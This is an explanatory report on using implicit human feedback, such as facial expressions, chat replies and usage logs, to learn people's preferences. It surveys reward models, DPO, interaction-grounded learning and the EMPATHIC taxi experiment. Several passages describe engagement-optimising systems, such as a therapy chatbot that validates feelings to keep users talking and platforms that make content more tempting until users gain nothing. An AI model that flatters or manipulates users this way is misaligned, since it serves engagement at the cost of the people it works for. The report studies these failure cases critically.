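# Implicit human feedback as a way to align AI agents with human preferences, and what products built on it would need

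## What implicit human feedback is and why it might help with alignment

Implicit human feedback is information people reveal about how well an AI agent is doing when they aren't trying to instruct it. For example, the owner of a robot vacuum might frown when it misses the same corner of the living room for the third evening in a row. She presses no button and says nothing, but a camera on the robot could record her expression, and the robot might learn from it.

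If a robot turns away from a corner and its owner frowns, the robot can't learn much from that one frown. The frown suggests that something in the last few seconds went badly, but it doesn't show that the corner was the problem or which route the robot should have taken. The owner may be frowning at the noise, or at a message on her phone. A record of many evenings is more useful. If she frowns mostly when the robot turns away from that corner, and rarely otherwise, a program could pick up the pattern and try something else there. Researchers want to use such patterns for preference alignment, which means making an agent act as the people it serves want it to act.

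### Explicit feedback, implicit feedback and the cases in between

Explicit feedback is a rating, comparison, correction or instruction that a person gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a choice between two answers, or "do the kitchen first". Microsoft's design guideline *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs* likewise reserves "explicit" for information that users intentionally provide to improve the system. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar distinction from the research literature, which they find helpful but rather broad. People give explicit feedback consciously, whereas a system has to infer implicit feedback, for instance from a facial expression. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of advice for product teams, instead defines implicit feedback by its source,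 as data about behaviour in a product's logs, such as how often a user accepts or rejects a recommendation.

There are two kinds of implicit feedback, bodily reactions and behavioural traces. Bodily reactions include facial expressions, head movements, tone of voice, shifts of gaze and brain responses, and recording them requires pointing a sensor at a person. People leave behavioural traces by using a product, such as when they move the mouse, copy an answer, edit it, ask for a new one or carry on with the conversation. Server logs collect these traces whether or not anyone plans to learn from them.

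Some feedback is hard to classify as explicit or implicit. For example, a user asks a chatbot for a chart, gets one, and replies, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which gives this example, counts the reply as implicit feedback because it implies that the first chart did not fully satisfy the user. But the user also deliberately typed an instruction. It seems best to treat the message as both an explicit request about the next chart and an implicit judgment of the first. The implicit judgment is somewhat unreliable, since the user may have thought of labels only after seeing the chart.

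Users often give feedback on a chatbot's answer in their replies. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) automatically searched for feedback in the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations from each of two public collections of chatbot logs. They found it in 454 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 485 from WildChat. The share of all conversations would be lower, because those that end after one question contain no reply to the chatbot's answer.

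Some deliberate acts look like traces. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of personalised recommendation feeds, describes users who consciously change their behaviour to influence what the feed shows them. Someone who scrolls past a video quickly to change future recommendations may leave the same log entry as someone who is bored, in which case the log doesn't show which of them meant to instruct the system.

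### How an agent learns what people want

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. A robot vacuum reads its sensors and drives its wheels, and a chatbot reads a conversation and writes a reply. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. For example, it might give the vacuum one point for each patch of floor it cleans and minus five for knocking over a vase.

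Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, traces the idea partly to theories of animal learning: when an action brings a positive reward, the agent becomes more inclined to repeat it. The agent tries to maximise an expected sum over time,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

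where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Because later rewards still count for something, a vacuum can learn to cross a clean hallway, which earns it nothing, to reach a dirty bedroom.

Somebody has to write the rule, and this is hard. One point per patch leaves out the owner's wish for quiet during dinner. Metz and colleagues remark that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. The reward function that would describe everything the owner wants is the hidden reward. The agent cannot observe it directly and has to estimate it from what she says and does. (In some cases there may be nothing so tidy to estimate: Metz and colleagues add that where people judge by subjective and inconsistent taste, a true reward function might not exist.)

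A reward model is one such estimate. Engineers train it to predict how much people prefer an output, then use its predictions in place of a reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one at Meta on a million examples from the company's chatbot, each labeled with whether the user had left a heart emoji. Given a conversation and the chatbot's reply, the model predicts the probability that the user will attach a heart to that reply.

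Chatbot developers more often train reward models on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same question and an annotator picks the better one. Engineers train a reward model to give the chosen answer the higher score, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score well. If answers A and B have the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, a standard formula for the probability that a person prefers A is $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's.

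Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but skips the separate reward model, which makes training more stable and cheaper for comparable results, according to Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*. Suppose that a person preferred answer A to answer B. DPO scores each answer by how much likelier the language model has become to give it, compared with a frozen reference model:

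$$g(A) = \log \frac{p(A)}{p_0(A)}$$

Here $p(A)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, and $p_0(A)$ is the probability the frozen model gives it. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(\beta\,[g(A) - g(B)])$, where $\beta$ controls the margin between the two answers. This loss shrinks as A gains probability relative to B, with the frozen model as the baseline.

Implicit feedback could replace the annotator in either method. Learning from a reaction such as a frown requires a reaction mapping, a learned function that estimates reward from recorded reactions. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* proposes learning this mapping from people's faces first, then using it to teach an agent a task. For chat logs, Wang and colleagues build DPO pairs by taking an answer that left a real user dissatisfied as the rejected answer and having the language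 model write a new one as the preferred answer. No person confirms that the new answer is better, so the method assumes that it usually is.

### The case for it, and how rarely people rate

Advocates' first argument for implicit feedback is that it takes people no extra effort. Knox calls gestures, facial expressions and vocalisations "an abundant, naturally occurring channel of information", and argues that an agent could use them to do better "at no cost to the human". Demonstrations and critiques, by contrast, take attention and intent. Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot. Its maker can train it in simulation, but it still has to learn where its new owners keep things and which of its habits they dislike. An annotator in an office cannot know any of that. The owners could teach the robot themselves, but that would take up their free time.

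Implicit feedback should probably also represent a broader group of people than annotations or ratings do, because nearly everyone reacts in some way. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators, working from written guidelines, may not share the priorities of everyday users. According to Wang and colleagues, user ratings are biased too, because the people who bother to rate often hold extreme opinions. Implicit feedback could still be skewed, since some people's faces show much more than others'.

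Explicit feedback may also be rare. In *DRIFT*, Wang and colleagues write that only 1–3% of users are willing to give it, drawing on a guide that Tuomas Lounamaa published in May 2024 on the blog of Nebuly, a company that helps businesses analyse how people use their chatbots. Nine months after that guide, Brown (2025), speaking for the same company in *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly*, put the share at less than 1%. Neither *DRIFT* nor the announcement of Brown's talk explains how its figure was measured, and Nebuly has a commercial interest in a low number.

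Researchers with access to the logs have published better figures. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in the spring of 2025, covering about 36,000 turns. Han and colleagues report a rate for hearts on Meta's chatbot. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released on a public website in August 2022.

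| System | What the researchers counted | Share of messages | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs up or down | about 4.5% | 19% | 31% |
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% | 2% | not given |
| Meta's AI chatbot | Hearts only | about 0.1% | not given | not given |

Much of the spread comes from whether the rate is measured per user or per message. Someone who rates a single message in a long history counts as a user who gave feedback, but barely raises the share of messages rated. The setting probably matters too. BlenderBot's visitors had agreed to terms that allowed their conversations to be released for research, and many may have come to try it out, whereas Nam and colleagues attribute their own low rate to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. The "1–3% of users" figure is best avoided, because the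 only measured share of users in the table is at least ten times higher. The weaker claim does hold, since in the two products that people used for their own purposes in 2025 or shortly before, fewer than one message in a hundred got a response through the buttons that researchers counted.

The hearts are explicit feedback as defined above, because a user has to deliberately press and hold a message and then pick the heart. Han and colleagues call them implicit, and also observe that users often leave a heart to close a conversation on a warm note. Such a heart is closer to a goodbye than to a rating, so a reward model trained on hearts learns from goodbyes as well as ratings.

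Implicit feedback is more plentiful than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, at least in the Google logs. An automatic sentiment classifier found negative feeling in about 7% of turns and positive feeling in about 1%, together more than 13 times as many turns as had a rating. Negative feedback was also more common in WildFeedback (Wang et al.), where GPT-4 labelled public ChatGPT conversations and found dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in 5%. Most turns still contain no such feedback, and an agent that learned from the rest would learn mainly about its failures.

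### Objections, and the evidence that bears on them

Critics may still doubt that these reactions are informative enough. A user who interacts with content may be trying to dismiss it or giving in to a passing curiosity, and Google PAIR warns product teams against concluding that she wants more of it. Many reactions have nothing to do with the agent. Nam and colleagues list personality and stress among the influences on what developers type, and their classifier often mistook pasted error messages for negative sentiment until they added a step to separate out the human-written text. Even a genuine reaction to an answer shows only how it struck the user, which may differ from her considered preference, meaning what she would endorse on reflection. She may be frustrated by a correct answer she does not understand, or pleased by a subtly wrong one. Implicit feedback also raises privacy concerns,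 because recordings of an identifiable person's face, voice or clicks are personal data. "No cost to the human" is true of the vacuum owner's time and attention, but not of her privacy, since she has a camera in her living room. Google PAIR advises companies to ask permission up front and to let users opt out of having their behaviour logged, and the law also sets limits.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the approach can work anyway. Theory can show what a reaction could reveal about the hidden reward if sensors and classifiers were perfect. In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the task and know which actions were good, so they can check whether facial expressions or brain responses differ between good and bad actions, though volunteers filmed watching a simple game may not behave as they would at home. Experiments that record gaze and mouse movement while people read AI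 answers are closer to everyday chatbot use. Product logs cover many ordinary users, but the company seldom knows what those users really wanted. Cases in which developers made a system worse by training it on user reactions show what can happen when an agent is rewarded for producing the reaction instead of doing the job. Separately, the law determines whether a company may record these reactions, and user surveys indicate whether people would let it.

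## Theory: what a reaction can and cannot reveal about a preference

### The formal problem

How much an agent can learn from a frown depends on how much more often its owner frowns at bad actions than at good ones. Yuchen Cui, Knox and colleagues made this precise when they defined the problem of learning from implicit human feedback for their EMPATHIC framework. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task:

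$$\langle S, A, T, R, d_0, \gamma \rangle$$

For a robot vacuum, the symbols mean the following:

- $S$ is the set of states, such as where the vacuum is and which patches of floor are dirty.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as driving forward or turning.
- $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R$ is the reward function.
- $d_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state.
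- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less.

Ordinarily the agent receives a reward from $R$ after each step. In the new problem the reward function belongs to a person, and the agent sees only her reactions:

$$\langle S, A, T, R^{\mathcal{H}}, X^{\mathcal{H}}, \Xi, d_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The $\mathcal{H}$ stands for the human, and $R^{\mathcal{H}}$ is her hidden reward. $X^{\mathcal{H}}$ is the set of observations that could contain a reaction, such as camera clips. The observation function $\Xi$ gives the probability of each observation, given her hidden reward and the agent's trajectory (the sequence of states and actions so far). The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible under $R^{\mathcal{H}}$.

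Each state in $S$ includes everything that affects the person's reactions, such as her mood and the message on her phone. Metz and colleagues similarly treat feedback as depending on the person's state, including what she knows and how tired she is. A robot vacuum can't observe most of this, so in practice it is uncertain about her circumstances as well as her preferences.

Knox and his co-authors also assume that the hidden reward stays fixed, while the reactions can change as the person's understanding of the task and the agent changes. The owner may stop smiling at a clean corner because she has got used to it, even though she values it as much as ever.

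### How much one smile is worth

Suppose that a person smiles 60% of the time when she likes an action and 30% of the time when she doesn't. The agent starts out thinking that she is equally likely to like or dislike what it just did. If she smiles, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{like} \mid \text{smile}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 67\%$$

Now suppose that half the time she is reacting to something else, and that she then smiles 40% of the time whatever the agent does. Her chance of smiling becomes 50% after an action she likes (halfway between 60% and 40%) and 35% after one she dislikes. A smile now raises the agent's estimate to only 59%.

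One smile is weak evidence in either case, so the agent needs many observations. Suppose she likes the action and the agent counts both smiles and straight faces. To become 95% confident that she likes it, the agent needs roughly 15 observations if she is always reacting to the action, and roughly 60 if she is distracted half the time. Distraction halves the gap between the two smile rates, from 30 percentage points to 15, which roughly quadruples the number of observations required. These figures also assume that the reactions are independent. If a good mood keeps her smiling all evening, ten smiles that evening are much weaker evidence than ten smiles on separate days.

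The agent also has to know the 60% and the 30%, or at least the ratio between them. To estimate such relationships, Knox and his co-authors film people watching an agent whose rewards the researchers already know, pay them according to how well the agent does, and train a reaction mapping on the labelled recordings. But a mapping trained on other people might be wrong about a particular user. A smile can express frustration as well as satisfaction, and in the EMPATHIC recordings smiles did not track good or bad events closely. If someone smiles equally often at good and bad events, her smile should leave the agent's estimate at 50%. If she smiles more when she is frustrated, an agent that relies on the 60% and 30% will learn the opposite of what she wants.

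### Treating a reaction as a choice

Researchers could avoid collecting labelled recordings if they knew in advance how behaviour depends on reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general formula for this. They treat what a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she tends to choose options that are better according to her hidden reward. The probability that she chooses option $c^*$ is

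$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

Here $r$ is a reward function she might have and $C$ is the set of options. The grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, because $r$ scores behaviour and can't directly score a button press or a sentence. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably she chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is very large she almost always picks the best.

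For example, suppose the owner switches her vacuum off as it heads towards a vase. She could have done nothing, so $C$ contains "off" and "do nothing". "Off" translates into the vacuum's path so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing" translates into the path it was about to take. Let standing still be worth 0 to her, and suppose the agent is unsure whether carrying on would be worth −2 or +2. With $\beta = 1$, she would press the button 88% of the time if the value is −2 and 12% of the time if it is +2. If the agent initially considers the two values equally likely, seeing her press the button raises the probability of −2 to 88%. If she is less reliable, with $\beta = 0.5$, it rises only to 73%.

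The formula generalises the one engineers use to train reward models on comparisons. If the two options are answers A and B, and $\beta = 1$, it reduces to $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$.

Jeon and colleagues write that people "leak" information about what they want. A robot could learn from someone who pushes it aside, though that person may only be trying to get past, and from someone who lines up shoes by the door without thinking about robots. Both people are choosing what to do, however, and none of the types of feedback that the paper works through is an involuntary reaction, such as an involuntary frown.

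One could try to extend the formula to frowns by borrowing its treatment of reward and punishment. According to studies that Jeon and colleagues cite, people reward or punish a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. They therefore translate a reward into what the robot did, and a punishment into what the person had expected it to do. Putting a smile and a frown in place of the reward and the punishment gives

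$$P(\text{frown}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(\xi_{\text{expected}}) - r(\xi_{\text{actual}})\,]\big)$$

where each $\xi$ is a trajectory. This seems like a reasonable curve, since a frown becomes more likely the further the robot falls short of expectations.

However, the original justification for the formula no longer applies. People press an off button to get something they want, such as an unbroken vase, but they frown at a vacuum even when it has no camera and frowning gets them nothing. So $\beta$ would measure how expressive someone's face is rather than how rational she is, and it would be close to zero for a person with strong preferences and a still face. Researchers would probably need labelled recordings again to estimate $\beta$ for each person. The formula also ignores frowns at other things, such as the message on her phone.

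On the other hand, Knox and his co-authors cite some psychologists who regard facial expressions as tools for influencing other people. If so, a frown may be more like a choice than it appears, although the owner would then frown less when she thinks nobody is watching. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their approach won't apply to every type of feedback. For involuntary reactions, it is probably best to treat the formula as a convenient curve to fit to data, and not to rely on it where there is no data.

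### Learning what reactions mean without labels

An agent can sometimes work out what a person's reactions mean by trying different actions, even if nobody tells it which outcomes were good. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) proved this under certain assumptions. The work was motivated by devices such as a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's signals. In each round, the agent observes a context $x$, takes one of $K$ actions, and receives feedback $y$, which might be a brain recording or a picture of a face. Each round also has a reward of 1 or 0 that the agent never sees. The agent has to learn a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, at the same time as a reaction mapping $\phi$.

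The agent can't just look for the policy and mapping with the highest estimated reward, because a mapping that gives every reaction a score of 1 would win. Instead it compares each policy with one that is known to be bad, $\pi_{\text{bad}}$, such as acting at random, and tries to make the difference in estimated reward as large as possible. Xie and colleagues show that this difference equals

$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\phi, \qquad \Delta\phi = \mathbb{E}[\phi(y) \mid r = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(y) \mid r = 0]$$

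where $V$ is the true average reward of a policy. $\Delta\phi$ is the average score that the mapping gives to reactions after good outcomes, minus the average score it gives after bad ones.

In the smile example, suppose there are ten actions and only one is right, so random actions succeed 10% of the time. If the mapping scores a smile as 1 and a straight face as 0, then $\Delta\phi = 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$, and a policy that is always right gets $(1 - 0.1) \times 0.3 = 0.27$. If the agent instead scores a straight face as 1 and always chooses wrong actions, it gets $(0 - 0.1) \times (-0.3) = 0.03$. Since 0.27 is larger, the agent ends up reading smiles correctly.

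This fails if there are only two actions. Random choices then succeed half the time, both combinations get 0.15, and the agent can't tell them apart. The method therefore only works if random actions are wrong more than half the time. That could be a problem for a good chatbot. Most of its answers may satisfy the user, so its designers would have to find a clearly worse way of answering to compare it with.

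To learn which reactions mean success, an agent has to look at which actions, in which contexts, they follow. Grouping similar reactions is not enough, as Xie and colleagues prove with ten cases in which the feedback is a picture of a digit. In each case a different digit means success, and failure produces one of the other nine at random. If the agent acts randomly and succeeds 10% of the time, every digit appears 10% of the time in all ten cases, so the agent can't tell which one means success by counting or grouping them.

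In a simple experiment, the agent had to name handwritten digits. It received a picture of a 1 after a correct answer and a picture of a 0 after a wrong one, without knowing what either meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it named about 82% of new digits correctly, compared with 86% for an agent that was told whether each guess was right. Another version, which learned as it went, started with 4,000 random guesses. Random guesses harm no one in a simulation, but a product would have to make them while serving customers.

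The proof assumes that, once the reward is fixed, the feedback is independent of the context and the action, so a person must react in the same way to every success and in the same way to every failure. The pictures of digits satisfied this by construction. Xie and colleagues consider it reasonable for a smart speaker learning a user's personal expressions of approval, but unreasonable for raw brain signals, which are correlated from one moment to the next. Researchers often remove such correlations statistically before they analyse the signals. Faces can violate the assumption too. If the vacuum bumps into the cat, its owner may laugh whether or not she minds. The EMPATHIC reaction mapping relies on something similar, because it uses only the person's reactions as input, not what the agent was doing, so it can be reused on a new task.

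Later work weakens the assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets reactions depend on the action as well as the reward, which would cover the cat. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022), Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues point out that the same implicit signal on a recommendation feed can mean "anything from satisfaction to active dislike", and that people differ in how they communicate. Their method learns separate interpretations of the signals for different users. They tested it only in experiments. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later gave the first mathematical guarantees for feedback that depends on the context.

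### When expectations change

People's expectations of an agent depend partly on how it has behaved before, which is harder to account for. Suppose vacuum A cleans a difficult corner on 90% of evenings. Its owner takes this for granted, so she smiles at only 35% of its successes and 5% of its failures. Vacuum B cleans the corner on 50% of evenings. Its owner expects little, so she smiles at 70% of its successes and 40% of its failures. Vacuum A gets a smile on 32% of evenings and vacuum B on 55%. An agent that used smiles to choose between the two ways of cleaning would choose the worse one.

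Both owners smile 30 percentage points more often at successes than at failures, but their baselines differ. Xie and colleagues need the smile rate after a success and the smile rate after a failure to each stay the same across policies. Otherwise, the baseline doesn't cancel out when the agent compares a policy with random behaviour. They assume a stationary environment, one that doesn't change over time. Knox and his co-authors also leave changing expectations out of their model, and suggest that including them might improve it.

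*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version of the method so far. It extends the method to tasks with many steps, such as a conversation in which a chatbot asks questions before it answers. The agent gets feedback only at the end. Its total shortfall compared with the best possible policy grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ conversations, so the average shortfall per conversation shrinks towards zero. If a conversation reaches a point where every possible reply is equally good or bad, feedback can't reveal how good that point is, so the designers have to assign it a value, such as 0 when the chatbot can only answer "I don't know".

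In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the final reaction can depend on the context and on the state in which the conversation ends, but not on the earlier steps. The theory therefore assumes that a user who gets the right answer after eight tedious questions reacts just as she would have after one, unless the final state includes the number of questions. Her expectations could count as part of the context if the agent could measure them. However, the theory also assumes that each new context comes at random from a fixed distribution, which the agent can't influence. This rules out the owner whose standards rise because her vacuum has improved. Estimating her expectations from the vacuum's recent performance and interpreting each reaction relative to them might help, but none of these guarantees covers this approach.

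### Which preference a reaction reveals

Even an agent that interpreted every reaction correctly might learn a momentary preference instead of a considered one. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she hopes he will take it away.

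They model a user of an online platform as having two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and system 2 thinks ahead. The user sees a series of items, such as videos. After each one, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. While it does, each item gives it an average value of $\bar{v}$, compared with the value $W$ of doing something else. Each item also tempts system 1 with probability $p$, in which case the user automatically goes on to the next one. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 isn't tempted. The average length of a session, $T$, and its average net value to system 2, $S$, are

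$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that system 2 wants, and the second covers the time the user keeps watching after system 2 would prefer to stop. If $S$ would be negative, she stays away. The table gives examples for $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net value to system 2 |
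|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Somewhat tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

Sessions on two of these platforms average 20 items, but one platform is worth 20 units to its users and the other is worth nothing. A platform can't tell from session length alone which situation it is in. If it keeps making its content more tempting and changes nothing else, sessions get longer until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the content with the longest sessions gives users a net value of exactly zero. The platform in their model does this even though it is trying to make its users happy.

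If more tempting content is also more valuable to system 2, longer sessions mean happier users, up to a point. The model also treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. These considered preferences seem like the better target for an assistant that people rely on for advice or work, but some would dispute that they are the real ones, since an evening of silly videos can be worth having even for someone who wouldn't have planned it.

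The model covers session length, which is a behavioural trace, but not facial expressions or brain signals. Facial and brain responses are fast, so they probably reflect what appeals to system 1 more than what system 2 would endorse. How much that matters depends on how often the two systems agree. They probably agree about a vacuum that keeps missing a corner, since the owner would likely still want the corner cleaned after thinking about it. They are more likely to disagree when a chatbot tells someone that her business plan won't work, because she may dislike hearing it but decide on reflection that she wanted to know.

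*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models choice with two systems. System 2 maximises the person's utility, while system 1 chooses each option with a probability proportional to its attractiveness, which can include how familiar or eye-catching it is. The formula of Jeon and colleagues has the same mathematical form, with $\exp(\beta r)$ in place of attractiveness. An agent that fitted their formula to impulsive behaviour could therefore get a very good fit but mistake how attractive the options are for what the person wants.

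### Are reactions franker than ratings?

A defender of implicit feedback could reply that ratings are no better, because people may give a high rating out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. For example, a student might tell a tutoring program that its explanation was clear while her face shows she is lost.

Some evidence suggests that people describe their own preferences badly. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared what users said mattered to them with the choices they had made. Users ranked urgency as most important, but it had almost no correlation with their choices. The effort a task required was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6. Users ranked urgency only slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. But 66% of users mentioned urgency when they looked back, while it came up in only 20% of the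 reasons they gave at the time.

This only partly supports the reply. The study concerned deliberate choices and didn't measure faces or other bodily reactions. Explaining what generally drives your choices is also harder than saying whether you liked one answer, so people may be better at rating than at explaining. And even if reactions reveal feelings more accurately, they reveal only how someone feels at the moment. The person whose business plan won't work may be sincerely annoyed to hear it and still be glad a month later that she was told.

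### Whether users can correct the agent

Users might also change their behaviour to correct an agent that has learned the wrong preference. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how far ahead they would have to think. In the model, a user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and their impulsive system 1 decides for how long, while the algorithm optimises for engagement. For example, a therapy chatbot might keep people talking by validating their feelings instead of helping them progress. A user who wants progress can refuse to engage when the chatbot does this, but then loses any benefit that conversation would have had.

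Suppose that the tempting option is worth $r(a)$ to her and the option she really prefers is worth $r(b)$. If most of the algorithm's other users want the tempting option, it pays her to hold out only if she plans ahead for more than

$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}$$

steps. With values of 8 and 10, that is 5 steps. With 9 and 10, it is 10 steps, because she has less to gain from each improved recommendation. Users who don't look that far ahead go along with the tempting option, and the algorithm keeps offering it.

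Shirali finds that a small button for expressing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. In the example with values of 8 and 10, suppose that the tempting option holds people's attention twice as long as the other, and that pressing the button subtracts 0.5 from the value the user gets. The user then has to plan only about 3 steps ahead instead of 5. These numbers are illustrative, because the model optimistically assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies.

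The button is explicit feedback, and the result is a reason to keep one in a product that learns mainly from implicit feedback. A button may matter even more in products that read faces. It is much harder for a user to avoid looking amused than to avoid clicking on something, so she has less control over what the agent learns from her. She could learn to frown on purpose, as Knox and his co-authors note when they discuss people who manipulate such systems, but then she would be giving explicit feedback in a form that the agent may misread.

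## Laboratory experiments with facial reactions

### Watching a taxi for money

The theory works only if people react differently to good and bad actions, and only experiments can show whether they do. Knox and his co-authors tested this with facial reactions in the 2020 EMPATHIC study. As far as they knew, it was the first attempt to have a system learn from people who had not been asked to teach or react.

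The researchers recruited 17 people aged 18 to 28, mostly computer science students, to watch a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Each participant started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions, and gained or lost chips depending on how the taxi did. At the end, participants exchanged their chips for a gift card. The researchers told them that the study would record their reactions for research purposes, but didn't explain the reason any further.

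Someone whose pay depends on the taxi presumably wants passengers and dislikes crashes, so the researchers could label the events in each video with rewards. They also made the taxi drive badly to give participants plenty to react to. After each pickup or crash, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, and it sometimes changed course on the way. Participants picked which taxi to lease, but their choice affected only its appearance. The researchers hoped choosing would make people care more about the result.

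### From a face to a reward

In the first of EMPATHIC's two stages, the researchers trained the reaction mapping. They ran the videos through OpenFace, a program that estimates head position and the activity of facial muscle groups, such as those that raise the eyebrows. They converted the head positions into frequencies of movement, which made nods and head shakes easier to detect. A small neural network took these measurements and assigned a probability to each of the three rewards: +6, −1 and −5.

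The researchers also had to choose which stretch of video to give the network. People who see a crash coming may wince before it happens, and others take a few seconds to react. Two of the authors watched the recordings without seeing the game and marked seven kinds of gesture, including smiles, frowns, nods and eye-rolls. These gestures tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The researchers tested time windows within that range, and the best one began at the event. An agent that uses this mapping therefore can't judge an action until the window ends.

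The researchers gave the network only the face as input so that they could reuse the network on other tasks. If the input had also included the map, the network could have learned that passengers are worth 6 without using the faces. With only the face, however, it can't distinguish a smile at a pickup from a smile at a narrow escape.

The mapping worked only for events that earned or lost money. The researchers also tried to predict subtler quantities from faces, such as whether each move was the best one available, but the networks never did better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect this is because successive moments of video look almost the same even when a good move is followed by a bad one. This limitation was manageable for the taxi, which detected collisions itself and used the face only to estimate what each object was worth. A chatbot would have more trouble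 because it would not be obvious which part of a long answer caused a frown.

### How well the mapping worked

Before training the network, the six authors tried to do its job themselves. Each watched one session from every participant next to a disguised version of the game, in which coloured squares replaced the passengers, roadblocks and cars. They then ranked the three objects by value. The researchers scored each ranking with Kendall's rank correlation:

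$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. The authors averaged 0.209, ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.078). The best scored 0.569, ordering about 78% of pairs correctly, which was significant even after a correction for testing six people. Another scored −0.176. The faces therefore contained usable information, but most of the authors couldn't extract it reliably.

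The network's advantage was that it could combine many events systematically. Suppose that after each of three passenger pickups, it assigns a probability of 50% to +6, 30% to −1 and 20% to −5. If the agent started with no idea which object was worth what, it multiplies the three estimates for each value, getting 0.125 for +6, 0.027 for −1 and 0.008 for −5. Its probability that passengers are worth +6 rises from 33% to 78%, even though each reaction alone gave +6 only a 50% probability.

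The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on sessions held out of training (p = 0.0024). It had been trained to predict the hand-marked gestures as well as the rewards. Without the gesture task, it still beat chance, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.0207). In both cases, it had trained on other recordings of the same 17 people.

Gestures carried some of the information available to the network. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, typically by about a second and a half. But single gestures looked much the same after a $1 loss as after a $5 loss. If this holds more generally, facial reactions may be a better guide to whether something was good or bad than to how good or bad it was. An agent would need to know both to decide, for example, whether a faster route is worth an occasional bump.

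The researchers then tested the mapping on ten new people, with an agent that updated its beliefs and changed its driving while they watched. Because of the Covid-19 pandemic, they recruited friends and ran the sessions at home, without payment or a practice drive. In nine of the ten sessions, the agent earned more than a random policy would. In seven, it finished with a belief that would lead it to drive well, which chance alone would produce about a third of the time. It became confident in only three sessions that passengers were the most valuable object.

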